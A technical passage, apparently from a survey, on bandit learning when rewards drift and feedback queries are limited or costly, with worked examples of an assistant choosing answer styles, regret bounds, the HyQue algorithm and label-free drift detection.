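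During that block, the policy's only evidence of the change is one rating of one brief answer. That answer is useful with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4, so in six runs out of ten the rating is the same as it would have been without the change. In those runs the policy acts as before and gives detailed answers to nearly 2,000 questions, losing 0.2 on each, or about 400 in total. Its average loss is at least about 240. A policy that gave 100 brief answers would have a regret of 20 in the fixed world, but its blocks would be half as long, which would halve the loss to about 120. The product of the regrets in the fixed and changed worlds is the same for both policies, and it doubles for a run twice as long.

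In the full proof, the policy may spread its plays of the inferior arm unevenly. Garivier and Moulines therefore choose the block where the change happens at random, so the policy can't concentrate its plays there. They define the evidence in a block as the expected number of plays of the inferior arm times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its old and new reward distributions, which measures how quickly sampling can distinguish the two. They make the blocks short enough that an average block contains too little evidence to change the policy's behaviour much. The policy then loses the new gap on a constant fraction of the block's rounds.

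Standard algorithms for fixed rewards do badly under this bound. UCB-1, for example, plays the arm with the highest plausible mean, and its regret grows only as log T when rewards are fixed. Its worst-case regret with two breakpoints is therefore at least of order T/log T. Increasing the run length tenfold, from 100,000 rounds to a million, multiplies T/log T by about 8.3, so the regret grows almost linearly.

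No policy can keep both regrets below order √T, because if R is smaller than √T, then T/R is larger. Garivier and Moulines also give two policies whose regret is within logarithmic factors of √T if the number of breakpoints is fixed. One gives rewards less weight as they age, and the other averages only the most recent ones.

Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) note in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* that logarithmic regret is still possible if all arms change significantly at the same time, or if arms can only get worse. Both conditions rule out the situation in the proof, where a rarely played arm improves while the arm the agent usually plays stays the same.

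### One hidden improvement

The bound of Garivier and Moulines doesn't establish whether a policy can achieve every trade-off between the two regrets. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, answers this for a simple family of problems with n inferior arms and one better arm, the incumbent. The incumbent always gives a reward of 1/2 and the inferior arms give 1/2 − g, without noise. At some point, one inferior arm may improve to 1/2 + g and stay there. The agent knows all of this except whether, when and in which arm the improvement will happen. Playing the improved arm once reveals the improvement with certainty.

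Suppose the agent may have an expected regret of at most r if nothing changes. For runs of at least 16 rounds per arm, Zhang proves that the lowest achievable worst-case regret with one improvement is

Θ( min{ gT, g√(nT) + g²nT / (r + gn) } ),

where Θ means that the formula is right up to constant factors, both as a lower bound and as something a policy can achieve.

The fraction comes from the time the agent takes to notice the improvement. Each play of an inferior arm adds g to the regret, so a regret of r allows r/g such plays, and at least one inferior arm gets at most r/(gn) of them. Until the agent next plays the arm that has improved, its observations and choices are the same as in the fixed world.

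With g = 0.2, a single inferior arm and 100,000 rounds, a regret of r = 2 allows ten plays of the inferior arm. Spacing these plays evenly divides the run into eleven gaps of about 9,100 rounds. Even spacing is best because a change is more likely to fall into a longer gap and also takes longer to notice there. An improvement at a random moment goes unnoticed for half a gap on average, or about 4,500 rounds, and the loss is about 900.

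The term g√(nT) comes from the regret that looking itself adds. An agent that looks at the inferior arms very often has high regret in the fixed world, and nearly the same regret if the improvement comes only in the last round. Raising r beyond g√(nT) therefore doesn't help.

Zhang shows that a simple policy can achieve this frontier. In each round, it plays a random inferior arm with probability p and the incumbent otherwise. Once it sees an improved arm, it plays that arm until the end. If nothing changes, its regret is gpT. If one arm improves, the policy takes n/p rounds on average to find it, which adds at most about gn/p to the regret. With p = √(n/T), the two amounts are equal and add up to 2g√(nT). For a smaller r, the policy lowers p to r/(gT).

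The table gives the value of the formula, without constants, for the same example.

| Regret allowed if nothing changes (r) | Plays of the inferior arm this allows | Regret with one hidden improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10,100 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,900 |
| 20 | 100 | 260 |
| 63 | 316 | 130 |

In the second row, r = gn, the loss from playing each inferior arm once and then committing to the incumbent. The fraction is then g²nT/(2gn) = gT/2, so the loss grows linearly with T. In the last row, r = g√(nT). The fraction is then at most g√(nT), so the total is also of this order. It doubles when the run is four times as long and triples when there are nine inferior arms instead of one.

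Zhang notes that the conflict between the two regrets was already known, but Garivier and Moulines's proof does not cover this case because it needs rewards that leave some doubt about which distribution they came from. Zhang's policy works only because the agent knows the family of problems in advance. The lower bound holds for every policy, including those designed for more general problems, because a policy that doesn't use this knowledge can't do better than one that does.

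Zhang also derives how much worse an agent can do when it doesn't know how much the means will move. An agent that knows the variation budget is zero can safely try each arm once and commit. An agent that doesn't know the budget has to guard against a change, and in the worst case its regret exceeds the best possible rate for a known budget by a factor of at least order (T/A)^(1/4), where A is the number of arms.

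### What changes when rewards are hidden

In both of these models, the agent automatically sees the reward of the arm it plays, so it can miss an improvement in another arm but will see its own get worse. Suppose the mean reward of detailed answers falls from 0.6 to 0.1, while that of brief answers stays at 0.4. An assistant that sees a rating after every detailed answer would find about two of its next twenty rated useful, instead of twelve. An assistant that has stopped querying gets no ratings, so it keeps giving detailed answers and loses 0.3 per question until the end of the run.

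An agent that keeps observing rewards can still adapt slowly if it gives too much weight to old ones. Garivier and Moulines simulated three arms over 10,000 rounds. Two had fixed means of 0.5 and 0.3, and the third had a mean of 0.4 except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it was 0.9. UCB-1 responded quickly to the rise because it had rarely played the third arm, so its estimate of that arm was still uncertain. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first arm because it averages old and new rewards together. By a rough calculation, an agent that has seen 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9 needs 8,000 more averaging 0.4 before the overall average drops to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remained.

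Hidden rewards also make both of the exceptions that Besson and colleagues name less useful. If arms can only get worse, an ordinary agent needs to watch only the arm it is playing, and switches when that arm has fallen far enough. If all arms change together, the agent can detect the change from any arm. Both cases rely on the agent seeing rewards without querying. An agent that has stopped querying sees none, so it can suffer a linear loss even under these restrictions. It could detect these changes again by occasionally querying the arm it is already playing. Each query costs c, but the agent doesn't also have to play an arm that it expects to be worse.

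Each look at an inferior arm adds more regret than in Zhang's model, because the agent incurs the query cost c as well as giving up g. With g = 0.2 and c = 1, a look adds 1.2 instead of 0.2, so a regret of r = 20 allows about 17 looks instead of 100. Spread evenly over 100,000 rounds, the looks are about 6,000 rounds apart instead of 1,000. An improvement at a random moment then goes unnoticed for about 3,000 rounds on average instead of 500, which adds about 600 to regret instead of 100. These figures are only an illustration, because they keep Zhang's assumption that one look is enough. With noisy ratings, the agent would need several looks to be reasonably sure.

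The proof of Garivier and Moulines can also cover hidden rewards if one counts only the plays with a query, since plays without one provide no evidence. Once an agent has made its last query, every later block provides zero evidence, however long it is. A single block can then fill the rest of the run, which again gives the linear loss of Δ(T − s).

### Changes that do no harm

Changes add no regret for an agent that has stopped querying as long as the arm it chose remains the best, so the number of breakpoints can overstate a problem's difficulty. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, count only how often the identity of the best arm changes. With S such changes, K arms and T rounds, their method has a dynamic regret of order √(KT(S + 1)) up to logarithmic factors, and it doesn't need to know S in advance. If the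 means change a thousand times but the best arm stays the same, S is zero and the bound is the same as for fixed rewards.

Regret measures only what the agent could have gained by choosing differently among its arms, so an assistant can have zero regret while serving its users badly. If the users' needs change and both styles become useless, the assistant's regret is zero because no available answer is better than the one it gives. Since it no longer asks for feedback, nobody learns that the users are dissatisfied.

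Small reversals also lose little reward. Tucker and colleagues' threshold for committing to an arm applies here too, but with the remaining rounds, T − s, in place of the whole run, so it is about (c/(T − s))^(1/3). With a query cost of 1 and 80,000 rounds left, the threshold is about 0.023. The swap of 0.6 and 0.4 creates a gap of 0.2, nearly nine times as large.

The time left matters in the same way. In the example with one rating per 100 questions, the asking assistant loses 3,080 if the swap comes early enough for it to react. The silent one loses 0.2 per remaining question, so it loses less than 3,080 if fewer than 15,400 questions remain. If the swap comes after question 84,600, stopping for good is therefore the better policy, even though the assistant gives the wrong style of answer to the end.

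If a change later reverses, an agent that has stopped asking for feedback loses reward only while the change lasts. If the styles swapped for 2,000 questions and then swapped back, the silent assistant would lose 400 and then be right again without changing. The asking assistant would collect only 20 ratings in that time, too few to notice the swap, so it would lose about as much, plus the cost of its ratings. In the simulation by Garivier and Moulines, an agent that had committed to the first arm would have lost 0.4 in each of the 2,000 rounds when the third arm was better, or 800 in total, and nothing after that.

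Losses add up if such episodes recur. The silent assistant would lose 4,000 over ten swaps of 2,000 questions each. A single long episode can also do as much harm as a permanent change. Zhang extends the frontier to an improvement that ends at an unknown time and finds the same formula, because the worst case is an improvement that lasts a long time.

Finally, an agent can safely commit to one option through a change that it knows about in advance. Jiang, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts*, study an agent that may try K options for N rounds. The rewards then shift, and the agent must use one option for the remaining T − N rounds. Their example is an online platform preparing for the EU's data protection law, which the EU announced in 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018. Before enforcement began, the platform could test interface designs on a small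 group of users and observe how many customers each design won and how much privacy it gave them. Since the platform knew the new rules, it could work out what each design would earn under them.

Jiang and colleagues' algorithm reserves a fixed part of the trial period for finding the option that will be best after the shift, and uses the rest to earn as much as possible under the old rewards. If both periods are long, its regret is of order K^(1/3)(T − N)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case. The agent never changes its choice after the trial period, yet its loss grows more slowly than the length of the commitment. They also find that correctly predicting how the shift will reorder the options matters far more than predicting its size.

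## How many queries it takes to follow a moving reward

An agent that can't predict how its rewards will change has to keep querying. The number of queries it needs depends on the variation budget V_T, which limits how much the mean rewards can change. Even an agent that sees every reward without querying loses some reward when the means change, so this section starts with that case.

### The rate when every reward is visible

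Besbes and colleagues prove that with K arms, T rounds and a variation budget V_T, every policy has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least order

(K·V_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

They also give a policy that achieves this rate up to a factor logarithmic in K. With fixed rewards, the worst-case regret is only of order √(KT), so even a small amount of movement makes regret grow faster.

The proof uses a problem that is hard for every agent. It divides the run into batches of equal length and, at the start of each batch, randomly picks one arm to have a mean of 1/2 + ε while all the others have a mean of 1/2. Because each pick is independent, nothing the agent learned in one batch helps in the next. The agent needs on the order of K/ε² plays to find the better arm. If the batch is no longer than that, the agent often misses the better arm and loses on the order of ε per round.

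A larger ε increases the agent's loss per round but also makes the better arm easier to find, so the batches have to be shorter. Shorter batches mean more changes, each of which adds ε to the variation. Batches of K/ε² rounds give Tε²/K changes and a total variation of Tε³/K. Setting this equal to V_T gives ε = (K·V_T/T)^(1/3). Losing ε in each of T rounds then gives a total loss of (K·V_T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), the rate above.

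For K = 2, V_T = 1 and T = 1,000,000, ε is about 0.013, and the better arm changes about 79 times, or once every 12,600 rounds. The rate is worse than the √T that Garivier and Moulines reach with a fixed number of breakpoints because the hard world has many tiny changes, and their number grows with the length of the run.

If V_T grows in proportion to T, so does regret, even when the agent can query rewards without limit. This happens to the assistant whose mean reward takes a random step of standard deviation 0.01 after every question. The mean moves by about 0.008 per question on average, so a run twice as long has twice the variation. Asking for ratings still helps that assistant, but no schedule of ratings can make its loss per question shrink towards zero.

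Rexp3, the policy of Besbes and colleagues, periodically restarts a standard algorithm called Exp3. Exp3 keeps a weight for each arm and usually plays arms in proportion to their weights. After each reward it raises the weight of the arm it played, with a larger increase if it was unlikely to play that arm. Rexp3 resets all the weights every (K log K)^(1/3)·(T/V_T)^(2/3) rounds, about 11,000 in the example. Longer intervals make the estimates less noisy because they use more rewards, but the older rewards may describe means that have since moved.

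Besbes and colleagues simulated Rexp3 on two arms with a variation budget of 3, averaging 20,000 runs for each of several lengths between 3,000 and 40,000 rounds. Regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3). When they let the variation budget grow as 3T^β, the measured exponent rose from 0.76 at β = 0.1 to 1.00 at β = 0.9. The predicted exponent, (2 + β)/3, was somewhat lower in every case they tried.

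Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, replace Exp3 with MOSS, a relative of UCB-1, restart it on a similar schedule, and remove the logarithmic factor. With the explicit constants from their proof, the regret bound for two arms, a million rounds and V_T = 1 is about 660,000, compared with 12,600 from the formula without constants. The rates describe how regret grows with T, K and V_T, but they don't predict how much a given agent will lose.

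Finding the better arm in a batch takes many plays because the rewards are noisy. According to Zhang, less noise makes the means easier to estimate, but the agent still has to check arms that may improve while it isn't observing them.

### A limit on the number of queries

Li and Li study the same changing rewards when the agent may make at most B queries. They prove that every algorithm has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least order

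(K·V_T)^(1/3) · T / B^(1/3),

provided that B is at least K and V_T lies between 1/K and B/K. If B = T, the agent can query in every round, and the formula gives the rate of Besbes and colleagues.

The hard world is the same, but the agent learns only from the rounds it queries. Finding the better arm in a batch takes on the order of K/ε² queries, so B queries are enough for only Bε²/K batches. If the better arm changes that many times, the variation is Bε³/K, and setting this equal to V_T gives ε = (K·V_T/B)^(1/3). The agent then loses on the order of ε in each of the T rounds, because it bases most of its choices on the few rounds it queried.

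Li and Li's proof compares two versions of a batch. In one, all K arms have a mean reward of 1/2. In the other, a single arm has a mean of 1/2 + ε. Suppose the agent makes B_j queries in the batch. When all arms are equal, some arm must get at most 5/(4K) of the plays and at most 15·B_j/K queries, because the plays and queries are divided among K arms. Li and Li make this arm the better one in the second version. The agent sees rewards only when it queries, so its few queries on this arm limit how many more plays the arm gets. With two arms, the agent plays the better arm in at most five eighths of the batch plus a term of order ε√B_j, and loses ε in each remaining round.

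The table gives the value of the formula for K = 2, V_T = 1 and T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants. The last column uses the rate for fixed rewards with a query budget, which is of order √K·T/√B.

| Queries allowed (B) | Number of batches in the hard world | Gap ε | Regret if means may move | Regret if means are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.126 | 126,000 | 45,000 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 0.027 | 27,000 | 4,500 |
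| 1,000,000 | 79 | 0.013 | 12,600 | 1,400 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many queries when the mean rewards are fixed and eight times as many when they change, so the gap between the two columns widens from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 9 as B increases. The constant in Li and Li's proof is about 0.01, so the regret the proof guarantees for B = 1,000 is about 1,270, not 126,000.

### Ten spells and a thousand ratings

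If B stays the same while the run gets longer, the lower bound grows in proportion to T. No timing of the queries can prevent this. To see why, suppose the assistant answers a million questions and may ask for up to 1,000 ratings. The questions are divided into ten periods of 100,000. In each period, one style of answer has a mean reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5, and an independent coin toss decides which style is better. The means change at most nine times, by 0.1 each, for a total of at most 0.9, which is within V_T = 1.

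Suppose the assistant knows when each spell begins, which makes its task easier. If it asks for 100 ratings at the start of every spell, 50 per style, it picks the wrong style about 16% of the time. Each wrong choice lowers the reward by 0.1 on each of 100,000 questions, or 10,000 in total.

| Use of the 1,000 ratings | Expected number of wrong spells | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first spell | 4.5 | 45,000 |
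| 200 in each of five spells | 2.9 | 29,000 |
| 100 in each of ten spells | 1.6 | 16,000 |

The assistant that uses all its ratings in the first spell is almost never wrong there, but it has to guess in the other nine. The even split is best because the first hundred ratings in a spell reduce the chance of error from 50% to 16%, while the second hundred only reduce it from 16% to 8%. The assistant could do better by stopping its queries early in spells where the ratings clearly favor one option and saving them for closer cases, though it would still be wrong in some spells.

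If the run instead has ten million questions, split into ten spells of a million each, and the same 1,000 ratings, the assistant still gets 100 ratings per spell. It still picks the wrong style 16% of the time, because neither the number of ratings per spell nor the gap between the styles has changed. But each mistake now adds ten times as much loss, so the expected loss is about 160,000. For the loss per question to approach zero, the number of ratings must keep growing with the length of the run.

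### Restarting when the variation budget is known

If the agent knows V_T, it can come close to the lower bound with a simple schedule. Li and Li's version, Rexp3B, divides the run into batches of

T · (K log K)^(1/3) / (B^(1/3) · V_T^(2/3))

rounds. At the start of each batch, it runs Exp3 with queries for a share B/T of the rounds. For the rest of the batch it makes no queries. In each of these rounds, it draws one of the queried rounds of the same batch at random and repeats the choice it made there. At the next batch it forgets everything and begins again.

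With a million rounds and 1,000 queries, each batch has about 111,000 rounds, with queries only in the first 111. With 100,000 queries, each batch has about 24,000 rounds and 2,400 queries. Rexp3B in effect runs a new query-stopping agent in each batch, with its own commitment phase. Rexp3B's regret is within logarithmic factors of the lower bound for the same range of V_T, which includes the B = 1,000 case in the table.

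### HyQue, step by step

An agent usually doesn't know how much its rewards will move. Li and Li's main algorithm, HyQue, requires T and B as inputs but not V_T. It extends earlier work on bandits with free feedback that runs several learners on different time scales and restarts them when their rewards are no longer consistent with each other.

1. **Growing blocks.** HyQue sets b = 2T/B, rounded up, and works through blocks of b, 2b, 4b rounds and so on. With a million rounds and 100,000 queries, b is 20, so the blocks have 20, 40, 80 and more rounds.

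2. **Learners on several time scales.** In each block, HyQue runs copies of UCB-1. One copy covers the whole block. Others may cover a half, a quarter, and so on down to b rounds. At every point where a copy covering a fraction f of the block could begin, HyQue starts it with probability √f. In a block of 160 questions, there is one copy for the whole block and, on average, 1.4 for stretches of 80 questions, 2 for stretches of 40 and 2.8 for stretches of 20. Where copies overlap, the shortest one chooses the arm and the longer ones pause.

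3. **Queries at the start.** Each copy queries in the first 1/b of the rounds in which it is active, and in at least one round. Afterwards it plays the arms at the same frequencies without querying. If it played an arm in 20 of 50 queried rounds, it plays that arm with probability 0.4 from then on. Short copies start at random moments and open with queries, so they break up the silent stretches of longer ones.

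4. **Extra queries.** The opening queries use only about half of the budget. HyQue therefore compares the number of queries so far with an even pace of B/T per round, and turns a silent round into a queried one if it has fallen too far behind. At question 500,000 an even pace would be 50,000 queries. HyQue tolerates a shortfall of about 3,200 in this example, so it adds queries if it has made fewer than about 46,800. The tolerance shrinks near the end of the run.

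5. **Tests for a change.** HyQue runs two tests in queried rounds. UCB-1 supplies an optimistic estimate of the best available mean. When a copy finishes its queries, HyQue checks whether its average reward is well above the lowest of these estimates, which suggests that some arm has improved. It also checks whether the estimates have on average been well above the rewards received, which suggests that an arm has become worse.

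6. **Restart.** If either test fails, HyQue discards what it has learned and starts again with a block of b rounds. The new blocks are short, so queries are close together just after a change.

The margin in both tests is a multiple of

ρ̂(n) = 6 · (log T + 1) · log(T/δ) · (√(K log n / n) + K/n),

where n is the number of queries in the test and δ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts. The test for improvement uses 9ρ̂ and the test for deterioration uses 3ρ̂. With two arms and a million rounds, ρ̂ is above 18 even after 100,000 queries. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test could ever fail in a run of this length, and HyQue would never restart. With one query in ten rounds, the test for deterioration could first fail in runs of tens of billions of rounds. Such constants make a proof easier and do not affect the rate, but a usable version would need much smaller ones.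 Li and Li report no experiments that could suggest which.

### Where HyQue's regret comes from

Li and Li divide the regret into three parts. Query regret is the regret from rounds in which the agent queries. These rounds form an ordinary changing bandit with B rounds instead of T, so their regret is of order (K·V_T)^(1/3)·B^(2/3). Error regret arises because the agent repeats its mistakes from the queried rounds in the silent ones. There are about T/B silent rounds for each queried one, so error regret is about T/B times query regret, which is of order (K·V_T)^(1/3)·T/B^(1/3). Drift regret arises when the mean rewards change between a query and the silent rounds that rely on it, and is of order V_T·T/B^(2/3).

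For two arms, a million rounds, V_T = 1 and 100,000 queries, these parts are about 2,700, 27,000 and 460, ignoring constants. The agent loses far more from having too few ratings to tell the arms apart than from acting on outdated ratings. Drift regret becomes relatively more important as V_T increases, because it grows in proportion to V_T, while error regret grows only with the cube root of V_T.

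HyQue's regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but under stricter conditions than Rexp3B. The number of queries, B, must grow faster than T^(3/4), and V_T must lie between 1/K and √B/K. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, so the theorem doesn't cover 1,000 queries. Both conditions keep drift regret below error regret. The estimate of drift regret assumes that stretches without queries last no longer than about T/B^(2/3) rounds. Li and Li can show that longer stretches are unlikely only when B^(2/3) is much larger than √T, which means that B is well above T^(3/4).

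The argument about silent stretches also contains an approximation. Short copies become less likely to start as the block gets longer, but the calculation uses a probability tied to one fixed scale. In the longest blocks, the copies start less often than the calculation assumes, so the constants there are uncertain at best.

HyQue applies to bandits. Li and Li sketch how to extend it to bandits in which the agent sees some features of each situation, or to some forms of reinforcement learning, by replacing UCB-1 with a learner for those settings. But they list reinforcement learning with changing rewards and limited feedback as an open problem. They also note that B must be set in advance, although in practice the amount of feedback people give can vary.

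### When each query has a price

HyQue uses nearly all of its B queries even if nothing ever changes. If each query costs c instead, the agent has to choose B itself. More queries raise the total price cB but reduce the loss from wrong choices. Taking the lower bound as a guide to that loss, the total is about

c·B + (K·V_T)^(1/3) · T / B^(1/3),

which is smallest at B = (K·V_T)^(1/4) · (T/3c)^(3/4). At this point the total is of order

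(c·K·V_T)^(1/4) · T^(3/4).

This rate is calculated from Li and Li's bound, and they do not state it as a theorem. Their theorem for HyQue does not quite cover this case, because it requires B to grow faster than T^(3/4) and the best B grows exactly at that rate. Rexp3B has no such restriction, so an agent that knows V_T can use it to achieve the rate up to logarithmic factors.

The same calculation with fixed rewards gives (cK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which matches Tucker and colleagues' rate. Across the four cases, penalizing reward queries and letting the mean rewards change each make regret grow faster.

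| Worst-case regret | Every reward is free to see | Each observed reward costs c |
|---|---|---|
| Means are fixed | (KT)^(1/2) | (cK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |
| Means may move by V_T in total | (K·V_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | (c·K·V_T)^(1/4) · T^(3/4) |

With a query cost of 0.2, two arms, V_T = 1 and a million questions, the best B is about 55,000 ratings, or one for every 18 questions. The total is about 44,000, of which 11,000 comes from the ratings and about 33,000 from wrong answers. With fixed rewards, the best B is about 23,000 and the total is about 14,000. As before, these figures leave out constants and only indicate scale.

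The timing of the queries differs more than their number. In a fixed world, the assistant asks for all 23,000 ratings at the start and then stops. In a changing world, it has to spread its 55,000 ratings over the whole run. The share of questions with a rating falls slowly as the run gets longer. In a run sixteen times as long, the assistant would ask for a rating after one question in 36 instead of one in 18. Its total loss would be eight times as high, compared with about 6.3 times in a fixed world.

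The best B also depends only weakly on V_T. If the means move sixteen times as much, the assistant should ask twice as often, and its loss doubles. A wrong guess for V_T is therefore not very serious, unless the agent assumes no movement at all, in which case it has the same linear loss as an agent that stops querying.

### Paid observations when an opponent sets the rewards

Research on adversarial bandits offers another way to keep an agent asking. In these problems, the rewards need not follow any distribution, and an opponent may choose them in advance for every arm and round. Seldin and colleagues introduced the version with paid observations in 2014. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) describes this model, in which the agent plays one arm each round and may pay c for each arm whose reward it wants to see, whether or not it played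 that arm. The assistant in the earlier examples can only ask about the answer it gave, but in this model it could give a detailed answer and pay to learn how useful a brief one would have been.

Seldin and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds of order T^(2/3). Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, give their upper bound as

(c·K·log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √(T log K).

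Roughly balancing the query cost against the loss from noisy estimates explains the main term of the bound. Suppose the agent looks at each arm with a fixed probability p in every round, for a total query cost of cKpT. It divides each reward it sees by p to make up, on average, for the rewards it didn't look at. A smaller p makes these estimates noisier, and the resulting loss is of order √(T log K / p). The query cost and this loss are equal when p = (log K/T)^(1/3)/(cK)^(2/3), and both then match the main term. For two arms, a query cost of 0.2 and a million rounds, the agent looks at each arm in about 1.6% of the rounds, throughout the run. It can't safely stop, because the opponent might change the rewards near the end.

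An agent that guards against an opponent wastes queries if the rewards are fixed. Tsuchiya and Ito therefore look for "best-of-both-worlds" guarantees that one algorithm does well in both cases without being told which it faces. Their method, follow-the-regularized-leader, adds up each arm's estimated losses and favours arms with low totals, with an extra term that keeps it from concentrating too quickly on one arm. In each round it adjusts both its probability of querying and its learning rate. Against an opponent, its regret is of the same order as the bound of Seldin and colleagues. If the rewards are fixed and one arm is clearly best by a gap Δ, its regret is of order max(c, 1)·K·log K·log T/Δ², which grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T.

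Baudry and colleagues extend this to settings where the agent sees a description of each situation, such as the topic of a question, and the mean reward of each arm is a linear function of that description. They write that an agent in a fixed world should eventually become confident enough to request feedback only rarely, while one that faces an opponent has to keep requesting it. They give two algorithms, both with a worst-case regret of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. One has the better dependence on T when rewards are fixed but may do badly if some situations are very rare. The other avoids this weakness but has more logarithmic factors. Their guarantees also cover rewards that are mostly fixed but deviate by a limited total amount, with a loss that increases with the deviation.

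### Why a good bound against an opponent doesn't show tracking

These agents keep asking for feedback while rewards change, but their guarantees are about static regret. Baudry and colleagues measure this against the best fixed rule for choosing an action from the description. An agent can have low static regret and still fail to follow the change, as with the two styles that swapped halfway.

In the run with ten spells, suppose detailed answers are better in the odd spells and brief ones in the even spells. Using either style throughout earns an average of 0.55 per question, or 550,000 over the run, while always using the better style would earn 600,000. For two arms and a cost of 0.2, the bound above is about 7,400, ignoring constants. An assistant with exactly that much static regret could still be 57,400 behind one that always used the better style. Choosing by coin toss would leave it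 only 50,000 behind.

Follow-the-regularized-leader can fail in this way because it counts all past rewards equally. Suppose its learning rate is constant and its estimates have no noise. In the first spell, detailed answers build up a lead of 10,000 in total reward. In the second, brief answers are better, but this only brings the lead back to 0. The lead alone determines how strongly the assistant favours detailed answers, so it favours them as much while the lead shrinks as it did while the lead grew. It therefore loses in the second spell whatever it gained over random choice in the first. The assistant pays for ratings throughout and does no better than one that never asks and picks at random.

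It has no way to discard old rewards. Besbes and colleagues prove that restarting fixes this when reward queries are unlimited, and that any algorithm with static regret of order √T can replace Exp3. If the means move by V in total within a batch, the period between restarts, then the best single arm is never more than 2V behind the best arm of the moment, because otherwise that other arm would have been better throughout the batch. The dynamic regret of a batch is therefore at most its static regret plus 2V times its length.

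The same argument applies to paid observations, though this calculation is rough. With batches of D rounds, the static regret of each batch, including query costs, is of order (cK)^(1/3)·D^(2/3), and there are T/D batches. The movement of the means adds V_T·D. The total is smallest when D is of order (cK)^(1/4)·(T/V_T)^(3/4), and it is then of order (c·K·V_T)^(1/4)·T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Balancing query costs against Li and Li's lower bound gave the same rate. With a cost of 0.2, two arms, V_T = 1 and a million questions, the assistant would restart about every 25,000 questions, or forty times in the run.

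## New states and changed environments: what can be noticed without asking

An agent that spreads its queries over the whole run wastes most of them if the rewards change only once. It could save them if it could detect the change without querying. An agent in an MDP observes states and transitions without querying, so it can detect input shift, as well as changed dynamics in the parts of the environment it visits. It can't detect reward drift this way if the states and transitions stay the same.

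### Two worlds that look the same

The comparison of two worlds that showed the linear loss in a bandit also works in an MDP. Take two MDPs with the same states and transition probabilities but different rewards, and run the same agent in both without queries. The probability that it goes through a particular sequence of states and actions is

P(s₁) · π(a₁ | h₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

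where h_t is everything the agent has seen up to round t. No reward appears in the transition probabilities, and h_t contains no rewards either, so the product is the same in both worlds. Queries made before the rewards diverge don't change this.

Any alarm rule based on this data must trigger equally often in both worlds. If it triggers in 5% of runs where nothing changes, it also triggers in 5% of runs where the best action has become the worst. A more sensitive rule raises both percentages together. Watching the states therefore doesn't help detect pure reward drift.

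Research on data streams has found the same limit on detecting drift without labels. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), programs that lack labels can detect only virtual drift and "mixture" drift, in which the inputs and the labels change together. *STUDD* (2021), which proposes such a detector, and the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describe the same limit.

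A model's own confidence doesn't provide a way around this. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four label-free monitors on 1.37 million consumer loans made over 11 years. Lenders may wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower repays, so they need earlier warning. The monitors tracked the borrowers' features, the model's credit scores, the uncertainty of its predictions and the distribution of its confidence. When Solozobov artificially changed the relation between features and repayment but left the features alone, all four readings stayed exactly the same in every time window. This was inevitable because a fixed model computes its scores and confidence from the features alone, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on that argument.

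An agent that asks for feedback only when it is unsure has the same weakness. In *Active learning for data streams*, Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023) describe this as a common way to choose which items to label, and warn that strategies built for stable streams can do poorly once the stream drifts. After 500 ratings in favour of detailed answers, the assistant is confident that the user prefers them, and it stays confident when the user's taste changes. Asking when several models disagree doesn't solve this either, because models trained on the same old ratings will agree on the outdated answer.

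Detectors that don't use labels can still be useful, because the inputs and the best responses often change together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) identifies this as the assumption behind them. An assistant can get a hint from a user's questions when a new job changes both those questions and the user's taste, but not when the user just grows tired of long answers.

Rewards may also affect later states. A user who found an answer useless may ask the same question again. If the user starts doing this more often after detailed answers, the transitions have changed as well as the rewards, and the assistant can see a difference between the two worlds without asking for feedback. It still has to know that repeated questions mean dissatisfaction, which it could have learned earlier by comparing them with ratings.

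### Testing whether the inputs have moved

The usual test for input shift compares two windows of data. The reference window holds inputs from a period when the agent did well, and the detection window holds recent ones. One common measure of the difference is the population stability index. It sorts inputs into categories and computes

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) · ln(q_i / p_i),

where p_i is the share of category i in the reference window and q_i its share in the recent one. The index is zero if the shares are equal, and Solozobov reports that practitioners often treat values above 0.2 as drift.

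Suppose the assistant's user used to ask mainly about spreadsheets and now asks more about tax.

| Topic | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 60% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Letters | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Tax | 10% | 40% | 0.42 |

The index is 0.62, three times the usual threshold, so the test raises an alarm. If detailed answers are better for all three topics, the alarm is useless, because the assistant should go on as before. If brief answers are better for tax, the assistant now gives the wrong style to 40% of questions instead of 10%. The index is the same in both cases. If the user's taste reverses on every topic while each topic's share of questions stays at its reference value, the index is zero and the test raises no alarm.

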